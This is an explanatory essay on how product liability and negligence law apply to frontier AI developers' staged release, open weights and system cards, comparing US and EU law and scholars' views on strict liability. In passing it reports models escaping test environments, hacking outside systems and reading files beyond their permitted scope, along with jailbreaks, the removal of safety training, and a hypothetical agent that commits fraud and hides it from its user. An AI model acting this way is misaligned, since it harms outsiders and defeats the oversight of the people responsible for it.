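# How product liability shapes staged release and risk disclosure by frontier AI developers

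## How frontier models are released and how injury law reaches their developers

Product liability is the law under which makers and sellers pay for injuries caused by defective products. Judges and legislators developed it for products such as cars, drugs, machine tools and soft-drink bottles. In the last few years, injured people and their families have begun to bring similar claims over AI chatbots. Some of the defendants are frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The United States has little regulation of these companies, and *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that ordinary injury law will be the main means of governing them for now.

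Courts award damages after someone has been harmed, but developers make the most important safety choices earlier, when they decide who gets a new model, what to tell those users about it, and how closely to monitor its use. Injury law can influence those choices only through what developers expect they may have to pay.

### The forms of release

When training ends, a developer has a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters, and the software to run the model. The form of release determines who gets a copy of that file and who can only send requests to the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. For liability, four categories are enough: internal use, access for vetted partners, hosted release and open weights.

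Developers already use their strongest models internally, mainly to speed up their own research. Staff can log what these models do and shut them down at will. But in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked into another company's database. Ramakrishnan cites this episode to show that a model can injure outsiders before its release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, the company then tightened its controls by encrypting stored copies, setting up monitoring that alerts people who can stop a job, and restricting use at first before more staff could work with the model. This is close to a staged release inside a single firm. Internal controls cannot reverse a theft, however, because a developer cannot recall stolen weights.

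The next stage of release is access for vetted partners. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises researcher Toby Shevlane's idea of "structured access", in which the developer offers a model's abilities through an interface it controls, so that it can enforce rules of use, monitor use, and revoke access. A developer can cancel a partner's login, but if it has handed over the model's weights, say to a laboratory for testing, it relies on that laboratory's honesty and security, and one bad employee there may be enough for it to lose control of the model.

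Frontier models are usually hosted, meaning they run on the developer's servers and the public reaches them through a website or a programming interface. The developer can scan requests for signs of abuse, ask users to prove who they are, suspend accounts and change the model for everybody at once. It can also handle some requests differently. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The developer can also withdraw a model entirely. Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to both models stopped on 12 June 2026, after a US export-control directive.

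Users get around these controls with "jailbreaks", prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, and customers who are allowed to adapt a hosted model can remove the safeguards through further training. The developer sees the conversation but little of what users do with the answers afterwards, and withdrawing the model does not remove answers users already have.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer permanently gives up control by releasing them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The developer no longer sees how people use the model and cannot trace misuse to its source. Corrections reach only those who choose to install them. A small number of harmful training examples can undo the safety training, and once one skilled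 team has done this and posted the result, people with no skill can download it. Developers can try to mark a model so that they can recognise models derived from it, or monitor the sites that host modified copies, but Tse and colleagues regard such monitoring as underdeveloped.

Open weights also have advantages, some of them for safety. Outside researchers can examine the model's internals, which a hosted interface rarely allows, and defenders can run the model on their own machines. Tse and colleagues judge that the risk of misuse at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors, because the largest open models need so much computing power.

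Staged release means giving a model first to few or vetted users and widening access as evidence of safety accumulates. A developer can combine it with structured access, which determines what access each user gets. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024) gives two reasons for staged release. While a model is hosted for a small group, the developer can update or retire every running copy with little disruption, and a flaw discovered then has done less damage than it would have done among millions of users. The final stage can be the release of open weights, as it was with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI.

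### System cards

A developer usually publishes a system card with a new model, a document that reports the model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. The older term "model card" is still used, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the two overlap in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Both models have the same weights but different safeguards, with Fable available to everyone and Mythos to vetted users. Anthropic tested for catastrophic risks, hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model uses software tools on its own, and alignment, which roughly means whether the model behaves as its makers intend. Later chapters cover the model's possible welfare and its general abilities.

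Some of the contents are unflattering. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but did not conclude that it could replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that the model had exploited a weakness in an outside tester's system to read files it was not supposed to reach. But most of the tests were Anthropic's own, and other companies are not required to follow a common template and report the same things. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found technical categories of information in over 90 per cent of them, but safety-critical categories often in fewer than half.

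Developers also revise cards after launch. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised it on three later dates that month, once to correct health-test scores that a misconfiguration had distorted. In a lawsuit, it can matter which version was current on the day of an injury.

Customers, outside researchers and journalists read these documents. Regulators have an interest in them too, because developers now test their models partly to comply with California's transparency act and the European Union's code of practice. Lawyers also read them. When a family sued OpenAI in California in 2025 over a teenager's suicide, the company answered that the model had passed its mental-health testing, "as shown by the safety scorecard OpenAI publicly releases". Ramakrishnan quotes this answer as typical of developers, who defend themselves by saying they took reasonable precautions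 and pointing to their published tests. A plaintiff's lawyer can search the same publications for admissions.

### What an injured person must prove

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty, that it breached the duty (or, in a product case, that the product was defective), that the breach or defect caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

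*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) illustrates the difficulties with an example. A company releases a powerful model without carefully checking how people might misuse it. Within months, a criminal uses the model to write a computer worm he could not have written without it, and the worm does millions of dollars in damage.

Duty is easy to establish here because American tort law imposes on everyone a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property. The duty does not depend on a contract, so the owner of an infected computer can sue the developer without having been its customer. The duty is much narrower for purely financial loss or emotional distress. Ramakrishnan thinks that a buyer defrauded by a careless developer's AI sales agent has no claim against the developer under existing negligence law.

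Causation is harder to prove. The owner of the computer must show that this model, and not some other tool, helped to make the worm. She must also connect the damage to the careless part of the developer's conduct. If she complains that the company skipped a round of tests, she must show that the tests would have revealed the danger and that the company would then have held the model back or guarded it better. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil considers this a serious obstacle to holding AI developers liable for negligence. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. That seems right about courts in general, but how they will treat AI cases is still uncertain.

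A criminal may also misuse a model to injure someone, which makes the developer's role in the injury less direct. Courts tend not to hold a defendant liable for criminal misuse it could not have foreseen. But frontier developers often discuss misuse in public, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect those acknowledgements to help show that it was foreseeable. Discussing misuse candidly in a system card may therefore count against the developer.

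The last element, damage, rules out some harms people fear from AI. The cost of repairing infected machines qualifies, but election interference and a general loss of trust in what people read are hard to classify as personal injury or property damage.

### Negligence, strict liability and defects

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The company in the worm example would be negligent if a reasonably careful developer would have tested for misuse and added safeguards before release. Courts give weight to safety statutes and industry customs when they judge this, so if careful rivals routinely start with a small group of users, skipping that step would count against a developer.

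Strict liability is liability without proof that the defendant was careless. American law applies it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Under such a rule, a developer whose model broke out of a test environment and damaged other people's systems would owe damages even if it had taken every reasonable precaution to contain the model. Courts are slow to add to the list, and lawyers dispute whether frontier AI belongs on it.

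Product liability is called strict, but in practice it is partly based on reasonableness. Liability depends on whether the product had a "defect", and American law recognises three kinds.

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its maker's own design. If an installation fault leaves one server running a model without the safety filter that every other server has, and a user is harmed as a result, the harm comes from a manufacturing defect. Such cases are probably rare with AI. When a chatbot encourages a disturbed user's delusions, the tendency to do so is normally present in every copy, and Ramakrishnan doubts that such behaviour counts as a manufacturing defect.

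A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan. Under one test, set out in California's standard jury instruction, the plaintiff must prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing her harm. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how severe and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what its cost and drawbacks would have been. Under another test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than consumers legitimately expect. An AI example of a design defect is a chatbot that keeps giving practical information to a user who has shown clear signs of suicidal intent, when its developer could feasibly have trained it to stop and direct him to help.

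The remaining kind, failure to warn, means that a product's warnings or instructions are missing or inadequate. For example, a developer might know that its coding agent occasionally deletes files without asking, but sell it without advising customers to keep backups or limit the agent's permissions. The agent may still be worth having, but customers could have protected themselves if they had known about the risk.

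Defect claims are an awkward fit for release decisions because a defect is a property of the finished product. Who got access first, and how long the developer waited before giving other users access, are facts about the developer's conduct, so they fit more naturally into a negligence case.

### Deterrence

Lawyers and economists expect liability to prevent harm as well as compensate for it. A firm that expects to pay for harm has reason to prevent it, up to the point where prevention costs more than it saves. Suppose a developer believes that limiting a new model to vetted users for another month would cost $4 million and cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The delay would reduce the expected harm by $10 million. If the developer expects to pay for the accident in full, it waits. If it expects victims to win compensation only one time in five, its expected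 saving is $2 million and it releases now, although waiting would have been better for society as a whole. In general, a precaution is worth its cost *C* to the firm only if *C* < *q* × Δ*p* × *H*, where *H* is the harm, Δ*p* the fall in its probability and *q* the share of the harm the firm expects to pay for.

There are several reasons to think *q* is well below one for AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a woman whose bank password is stolen may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which developer's. Claims take years, and most settle. A firm also cannot pay out more than it has, so a company worth $20 billion stands to lose as much from a $20 billion disaster as from one ten times larger. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. However, a long and public lawsuit is unpleasant even for a company that expects to win, and the prospect of one can change behaviour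 without any judgment.

The developer's own choices also affect *q*, which makes the effect of liability on frontier models hard to predict. A given rule might encourage or discourage staged release, because a hosted model leaves logs that a victim might use, while a downloaded one leaves the developer with none. It might encourage or discourage honest disclosure, because either side can use a written account of a danger in court. It might also encourage developers to monitor their models after release, or make them better off not knowing about problems.

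## Which releases product liability covers

A victim can sue a frontier developer in product liability only if the model is a product and the developer distributed it commercially. Both conditions are hard to apply to AI. American courts disagree about whether software is a product, though the European Union has settled that question by legislation. Much of what a developer does with a model, especially early on, involves no sale.

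### Software and the idea of a product

American courts had physical goods in mind when they adopted strict product liability in the 1960s. Many followed the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an unofficial but influential summary of the law, which gives examples of products (a car, a water heater, a chair) but no definition. Its 1998 successor defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially, and includes other things, such as electricity, if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. A model on a remote server is not tangible, so it has to qualify by analogy.

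Courts also kept services and ideas outside strict liability. They excluded services because they did not want doctors, architects and engineers to pay for bad outcomes when they had taken proper care. On ideas, Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes a case about people who fell badly ill after using an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms. A federal appeals court dismissed their product claims because the book was "pure thought and expression", and distinguished it from navigation charts for pilots, which other courts had accepted as products. Someone has since been hospitalized because an AI system misidentified a mushroom. The system's answer resembles both the chart and the book, so there is good reason to doubt that the distinction will help much with chatbots.

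Courts have recently had to decide the question for phone apps and social media. A pedestrian in Florida sued the ride-hailing company Lyft after one of its drivers hit him, arguing that the app had distracted the driver. The trial court held in 2022 that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea it expressed. A Missouri appeals court also treated Lyft's app as a product in 2025. But two California courts reached opposite results about social media in 2023. A federal judge examined the platforms feature by feature and found that several features, such as endless feeds, were enough like physical goods to count as products. A state judge held that the platforms were not products, because each user experiences them differently and product law presupposes "a static thing", but she let the negligence claims continue.

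Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, would have courts stop using tangibility to decide what counts as a product. They would instead ask whether the reasons for strict liability apply, above all mass production and the risk of widespread harm. On this view, ChatGPT is a product because everyone gets the same underlying code, while a model adapted to one law firm's past work looks more like a service.

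### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first major ruling on a chatbot came in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had spent months talking to chatbots that played fictional characters on the company's app, Character.AI. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the product claims, arguing that the app was a service.

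Judge Anne Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat words, images and ideas as products. Some of Garcia's complaints were about words, such as the characters' sexual remarks and their comments on suicide. But Garcia also alleged design defects: the app did not check users' ages, gave them no adequate way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the conversations may have done the harm, but that on Garcia's account the design defects had made them possible. She therefore treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it.

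The ruling is narrower than Ramakrishnan's citation of it as holding that chatbots are products. Age checks and reporting tools are separate from the model, so a court can judge them without judging anything the model said. With many frontier models, the alleged defect is in the model's own behaviour. If a developer trains a model to please its users and it then endorses a user's delusions, the flaw is a design choice that appears only in what the model says. Conway's test does not clearly settle whether product liability covers such a case.

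The decision also has limited authority. It came on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, and the case settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the possibility that early wins like this one offer plaintiffs "false hope".

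Defendants were still disputing in 2026 whether product liability covers chatbots. In May, Google argued that a chatbot's changing outputs were unsuitable for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). In October, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing among other things that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

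In California, The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes suits against OpenAI that one San Francisco court will handle together. Of the eight suits discussed in the plaintiffs' motion, five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The Superior Court's order of 3 February joining the cases, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, despite its name. OpenAI could cite the state ruling on social media to argue that it is not. Legislators could settle the question, and EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* concerns one bill that would.

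### The European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability directive. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, so a hosted chatbot qualifies. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

The directive still leaves some harms out. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says victims can recover for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and loss of data. The directive excludes property and data used only for professional purposes, purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers only damage suffered by natural persons.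 If a criminal used a model to write a worm that wrecked a company's servers, the company would have no claim under the directive.

The directive's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, also exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book, from what counts as a product. A defendant could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information too. The better reply is probably that the advice results from running the software, and that the directive is meant to cover damage caused that way, but the courts will have to decide.

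The new rules cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The directive originally said "after 9 December", and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December". Member states must write the rules into national law, and Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that only Hungary had done so by June 2026.

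Older products stay under the old law unless someone substantially modifies them after the start date. According to DataGuidance, an update or a system's continued learning can amount to a substantial modification, and the law then treats the modified product as newly supplied. A developer that keeps changing a hosted model may therefore bring it under the new rules without releasing a successor. Previously downloaded copies of an open-weight model change only if their holders change them.

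Free and open-source software is exempt from product liability if its author develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. Posting it on a public repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market. The exemption ends if the author charges for the software or collects users' personal data for any purpose other than improving its security or compatibility. If a company builds exempt software into a commercial product, the company is liable for defects in that software and the original author is not.

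It is less clear which open-weight models count as free and open-source software, which the directive describes in terms of openly shared source code. The EU AI Act's own exemption for open models, as quoted by the European Commission site Interoperable Europe, requires a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model, and requires the developer to publish the weights. If courts borrow that definition, a model with downloadable weights but a restrictive licence may fall outside the directive's exemption.

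### From storage to open weights

American product liability applies to those in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products. Ramakrishnan argues that much of a frontier developer's risky conduct would therefore fall outside it, even if every court agreed that models were products.

If an employee steals the weights of a poorly guarded model and uses the model to kill people, product liability would not apply, because the developer has not sold or distributed anything. The developer can still be liable for negligence. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court held that laboratories holding anthrax had a duty to guard it against theft by someone who might use it to kill. The analogy is good for a model that could help make such a weapon, and weaker for one whose dangers are more ordinary.

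Internal use is also outside American product law. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that keeps a model to itself but uses it as a sales agent on message boards, where the model encourages a psychotic man's delusions about his brother. The man attacks his brother, who has no product claim because the developer never supplied the model to anyone. Actual incidents include the OpenAI break-in of July 2026, over which California has since sued OpenAI, and similar intrusions by Anthropic's models during testing, which Techdirt discussed.

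On paper, European law treats internal use differently. DataGuidance quotes the directive's definition of a manufacturer, which includes a firm that develops a product "for their own use". The directive also covers products put into service without being offered for sale. An unreleased model used in a developer's Paris office could therefore qualify. A model running only in California probably would not, even if it injured someone in France, because putting into service means first use within the Union. Companies could not claim in any case if a model broke into their systems.

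Developers do give outside testers the model, but usually not as a commercial transaction. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that considers a model too dangerous to release and gives a copy to a trusted evaluator, without discovering that a malicious insider works there. He concludes that product liability does not apply when the insider steals the model. That seems right for a real safety evaluation. It is less convincing for a free preview to likely customers, because the 1998 *Restatement* treats people who provide products to promote either their use or some other commercial activity as commercial distributors. Many early-access programmes probably combine safety evaluation with promotion.

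Paid access for vetted partners is commercial, whether the partner gets a copy of the model or only a login. Courts have long applied product liability to firms that lease goods, so it should not matter much that the developer keeps ownership. It is harder to say whether the partner is buying a product, because Sharkey's reasons for strict liability support different answers. A model with thirty customers is hardly a mass-market good, and a federal court in Hawaii once refused to treat diving lessons as a product partly because their market was so narrow. But a developer may restrict a model to thirty customers precisely because the model could do widespread harm. It would also be odd to call Anthropic's Fable a product and Mythos a service when both have the same weights.

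Even if the model is a product, the plaintiff may be unable to find a defect. Suppose the developer sells a plainly incompetent laboratory a very useful but dangerous model that nobody knows how to make safe. Ramakrishnan points out that the developer's mistake is its choice of customer, and that no safer design was available. Negligence law can deal with that mistake directly.

General hosted release is the clearest case of commercial distribution, and a free version that attracts paying customers should count too. If another company builds an app on the model, Sharkey thinks the developer may be liable as the maker of a defective component. But some failures in running a hosted model are hard to describe as defects. If employees ignore alerts that a customer is planning a cyberattack, the model itself may have no defect. The same may be true if a separate monitoring model, used only internally,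 misses the attack. Ramakrishnan thinks liability shouldn't depend on how closely the monitor is connected to the product.

Sharkey has argued elsewhere that plaintiffs can cite a developer's testing and other choices to support a product claim. Ramakrishnan agrees, but worries that jurors instructed on "alternative designs" will give those choices the wrong weight. Plaintiffs in many states can add a negligence claim, but it may fail along with the product claim. In a case against General Motors, a California appeals court held that a jury could not find a car's design free of defects and also find the company negligent in designing it.

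Product law's focus on consumers can make it harder for other people injured by a product to win claims. After a bomber turned fertiliser into a weapon, a federal appeals court rejected a victim's claim against the manufacturer partly because the victim could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A person harmed by someone else's misuse of a chatbot could face the same objection, since the chatbot may have done what its user wanted.

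Whether product liability covers an open-weight release may depend on the developer's motive. Ramakrishnan thinks that giving a model away to increase demand for something else the company sells is arguably commercial distribution, but that a release without such a motive almost certainly is not. He says courts should hesitate to extend product law to non-commercial releases because everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects. A hobbyist who put the free model into a small app for the public might have to pay for flaws he did not create. The directive avoids this problem for non-commercial software by exempting it. But under Gibson Dunn's reading, someone who substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer for defects that result from the change. That could apply to a company that removes a model's safety training and sells the result.

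### Incentives at the boundary

Developers have some reason to release models slowly, because they avoid product claims while they keep a model in-house or share it only with evaluators. Outside testing would be less attractive to developers if each evaluator's copy exposed them to strict liability.

But the same boundary weakens the incentive to be careful before release. Suppose people harmed during internal use must prove carelessness and win compensation one time in five, while people harmed after a public launch need only prove a malfunction and win two times in five. A safeguard that reduces expected harm by $10 million then saves the developer $2 million during internal use and $4 million after the launch. If the safeguard costs $3 million, the developer has a financial reason to install it for the launch but not before, although it reduces expected harm by the same amount in both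 cases.

The difference in practice may be smaller, because many design claims already depend on whether the developer acted reasonably. It should be largest when a model does something plainly unacceptable and nobody outside the company can tell which precaution failed. A break-in by an internal model fits that description fairly well. Ramakrishnan would close this gap within negligence law, by letting a jury infer that the developer was careless when its model behaves much as a criminal would. Victims of internal use could then get to trial without evidence of what went wrong inside the company, and courts would not have to treat the company as having sold the victims anything.

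Non-commercial open release is more troubling because it is irreversible, yet Europe exempts it from product liability and American product liability law probably doesn't cover it. The good reasons for sparing hobbyists and university researchers from strict liability are much less persuasive for a wealthy developer that gives away a frontier model. People harmed by the model would have to rely on negligence claims.

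## Strict liability and negligence

Courts deciding negligence claims have no fixed list of the precautions that reasonable care requires. The best-known test comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the barge's owner was careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it and *L* the loss an accident would cause. Economists usually apply this Hand formula to one precaution at a time, taking *P* as the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of an accident. A self-interested firm then makes the same comparison as the court, except that it counts only the share of the harm it expects to pay for.

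### Care and activity

In the earlier example, waiting a month cost a developer $4 million and halved a 2 per cent chance of a $1 billion accident, so under the Hand formula it would be negligent not to wait. If courts make no mistakes and the developer can pay in full, it will wait under both negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that releases at once expects to pay up to $20 million in damages, while one that waits spends $4 million and owes nothing if the accident happens anyway. Under strict liability, releasing at once has an expected cost of $20 million and waiting $14 million, because the developer still pays for the remaining $10 million of expected harm.

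The rules differ in who bears that remaining $10 million, and the economist Steven Shavell showed that this affects how much of a risky activity people undertake. If the release would earn $11 million before the cost of waiting, a developer under negligence makes $7 million and goes ahead, although victims can expect to lose $10 million. Under strict liability it would lose $3 million, so it does not release the model. In Shavell's terms, negligence controls only the level of care, while strict liability also controls the level of activity. Ramakrishnan illustrates the point with a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. Hardly any judge would let a jury call that negligent, but a driver who had to pay for every pedestrian he hit would take the longer route only if it was worth the extra risk.

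The result assumes that nobody else benefits from the activity. If outsiders would gain $5 million from the release and the developer cannot charge them, the release is worth $2 million to society, but strict liability prevents it.

### How product liability came to resemble negligence

Sharkey traces product liability through a series of new technologies. After the car arrived, courts let injured people sue a manufacturer they had never dealt with, but plaintiffs still had to prove carelessness, which was hard when the evidence lay inside a factory. The 1965 *Restatement* therefore made sellers liable for products more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, however careful the maker had been. Most cases then involved manufacturing defects, such as a hairline crack that made a Coca-Cola bottle explode. A court could identify the defect by comparing the bottle with the maker's own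 design, without having to find out who on the assembly line had made a mistake.

Later plaintiffs increasingly challenged a product's design or its lack of a warning. Almost any useful design leaves some danger, so most courts adopted some form of the risk-benefit test. Suppose a developer could have trained its chatbot to recognise users in crisis for $2 million, and that this would have prevented $6 million of expected harm without making the chatbot less useful. The design fails the risk-benefit test, and the developer's conduct fails the Hand formula for negligence, because the training would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented. For warnings, most courts ask whether the maker acted reasonably in what it told users. Ramakrishnan adds that even under the consumer-expectations test, the products that courts find defective tend to be ones whose failure already suggests carelessness.

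Even if models were classified as products, developers would therefore usually escape liability for harm that no reasonable redesign or warning could have prevented. Gabriel Weil thinks they should pay for that harm too.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil has developed his argument in several articles since 2024. Its steps are these:

1. Developers endanger people who have no dealings with them. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, points out that a dissatisfied user can switch to a competitor, but a stranger whom the model harms has no such leverage.
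2. Some of the danger remains even if the developer is careful. Nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable model reliably safe. As Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, puts the problem, a developer might use state-of-the-art safeguards and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid.
3. Courts judge carelessness narrowly. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether he was drunk, texting or speeding. It does not ask whether the trip was worth the risk, or whether a smaller car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask in the same way whether a developer used established tests and safeguards, and to leave aside whether it should have built and released the model at all.
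4. Even after a lapse, victims may be unable to prove that a particular precaution would have saved them. Weil imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities with fraudulent e-mails and hides this from the user. The victims would have to identify something the developer could have done to stop it.
5. Strict liability already covers abnormally dangerous activities, meaning uncommon ones that stay dangerous despite reasonable care, such as keeping a tiger. Training a frontier model is uncommon too, because only a few companies can afford it.

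He concludes that courts or legislatures should treat frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous. In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) bases a similar conclusion on developers' admissions that they do not know what their technology can do. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to blasting and nuclear waste.

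Weil also argues that strict liability gives developers more reason to research new precautions. Negligence requires only well-established precautions, so a developer that has adopted them all gains nothing in court by inventing a better one. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the remaining harm, so it saves money whenever it finds a way to reduce that harm. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply because they do not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

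### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law can cover the decision to release a model. In 2014 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by marketing a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case about a cricket ball that flew out of the ground and hit a woman, Lord Reid wrote that if cricket could not be played somewhere without creating a substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. Jurors also receive broad instructions about reasonable care, without the economists' distinction between care and activity. Drivers are not held negligent for pointless trips because social norms tolerate them, but Ramakrishnan sees no such tolerance for releasing a model that may behave dangerously in ways its developer cannot predict. He found no AI case in which the developer had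 argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and he thinks that argument would invite punitive damages.

If Ramakrishnan is right, negligence can also prevent the release in the earlier example. A court would compare the $7 million the developer gives up by holding the model back with the $10 million of expected harm, and would find the release negligent. If outsiders stood to gain $5 million, the court would count that too and find the release reasonable. On these figures, a negligence rule that courts apply perfectly to the release decision therefore does better than strict liability. But juries will not have such figures. They will have to weigh a model's benefits to millions of people against one severe injury, and they may well go back to asking whether the company ran the usual tests. Ramakrishnan shows that courts can find a release itself negligent, but it is much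 less clear that they would do so reliably. His reply also leaves Weil's argument about research largely intact, because a developer whose release was reasonable still pays nothing for any harm that results.

Ramakrishnan expects courts to be lenient about causation, as they have been when strict proof would leave a whole group of deserving victims without a remedy. When a company fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and such an accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. In an older case, a ship's captain did not search for a crew member who had gone overboard. The man had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing, and nobody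 could show that a search would have found him alive, but the court awarded full damages.

These cases could help a victim who claims that the developer skipped a test, if the model then failed in the way the test was meant to catch. They help less when nobody can tell which company's model a hacker used. Strict liability doesn't solve that problem either, because the victim must still prove that the defendant's model was involved. Ramakrishnan even suggests, while calling this speculative, that judges might become stricter about causation if they could no longer consider carelessness.

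The malfunction rule he proposes for negligence law would cover the case of the identity-stealing agent, letting a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour. Courts already allow a similar inference when an accident is the kind that rarely happens without negligence. A developer with good evidence of care could still win, but under a stronger version of the rule it would lose unless it proved it had been careful.

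Strict liability for AI depends heavily on how courts define a malfunction. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026) criticises the definition in the 1998 *Restatement*, which treats a malfunction as a departure from what the maker intended. That works for an airbag, which the maker intends to inflate under certain physical conditions. But a developer intends an AI safety filter to stop harmful content, so every harmful answer that gets through is a malfunction, however good the filter. Developers would pay a "perfection tax" on their safety measures. Geistfeld would instead ask whether the model was more dangerous than consumers expected after an adequate warning. His view may carry some weight with judges because the American Law Institute, which publishes the *Restatements*, has made him and Ramakrishnan the reporters of its project on AI, according to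 The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

### Benefits to other people

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model causes but could not collect all the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a completely general strict liability rule, the developer would owe the stolen money, although the model did what a good teacher does. A diagnostic chatbot that suggested a plausible but mistaken illness would also expose its developer to liability. Developers could reduce their liability by making models refuse more questions, such as those about safe doses of a common medicine, but many people who needed the answers would not get them.

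Shavell and Weil reply that governments should pay for such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, and still make developers pay for harm. Weil thinks letting developers avoid paying for harm is a badly targeted subsidy. Ramakrishnan answers that a grant to the company would not change how the model responds to a particular question, because the developer would keep the grant whether or not the model gave the dose, and would still save money by making it refuse. The government would have to subsidise particular kinds of answer in particular circumstances. He doubts that it could, or that legislators will try soon.

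The objection is convincing for ordinary advice, where the same information helps many people and harms a few. It is weaker for abilities such as designing new pathogens, which few people legitimately need. Some supporters of strict liability would limit it to such abilities. Ramakrishnan objects that the line is hard to draw: a model that can attack a power grid on its own seems abnormally dangerous, but it is less clear whether one that can find flaws in sophisticated software, or in simple software, is too. Defenders also need to find flaws, and once many models can do so, releasing another might do more good than harm.

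Precedent would also constrain a court. Judges have generally applied the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and an activity can stop qualifying once it becomes common. Legislators could ignore both limits. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would do so by declaring the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous.

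### Sharkey's case for product liability

Sharkey prefers product liability partly because it focuses on the product rather than on its developer's often opaque practices. A plaintiff could show that a chatbot gives dangerous answers by testing it, and could point to a rival's safer chatbot as evidence that a better design was feasible. Neither step requires evidence from inside the company, though such evidence would help.

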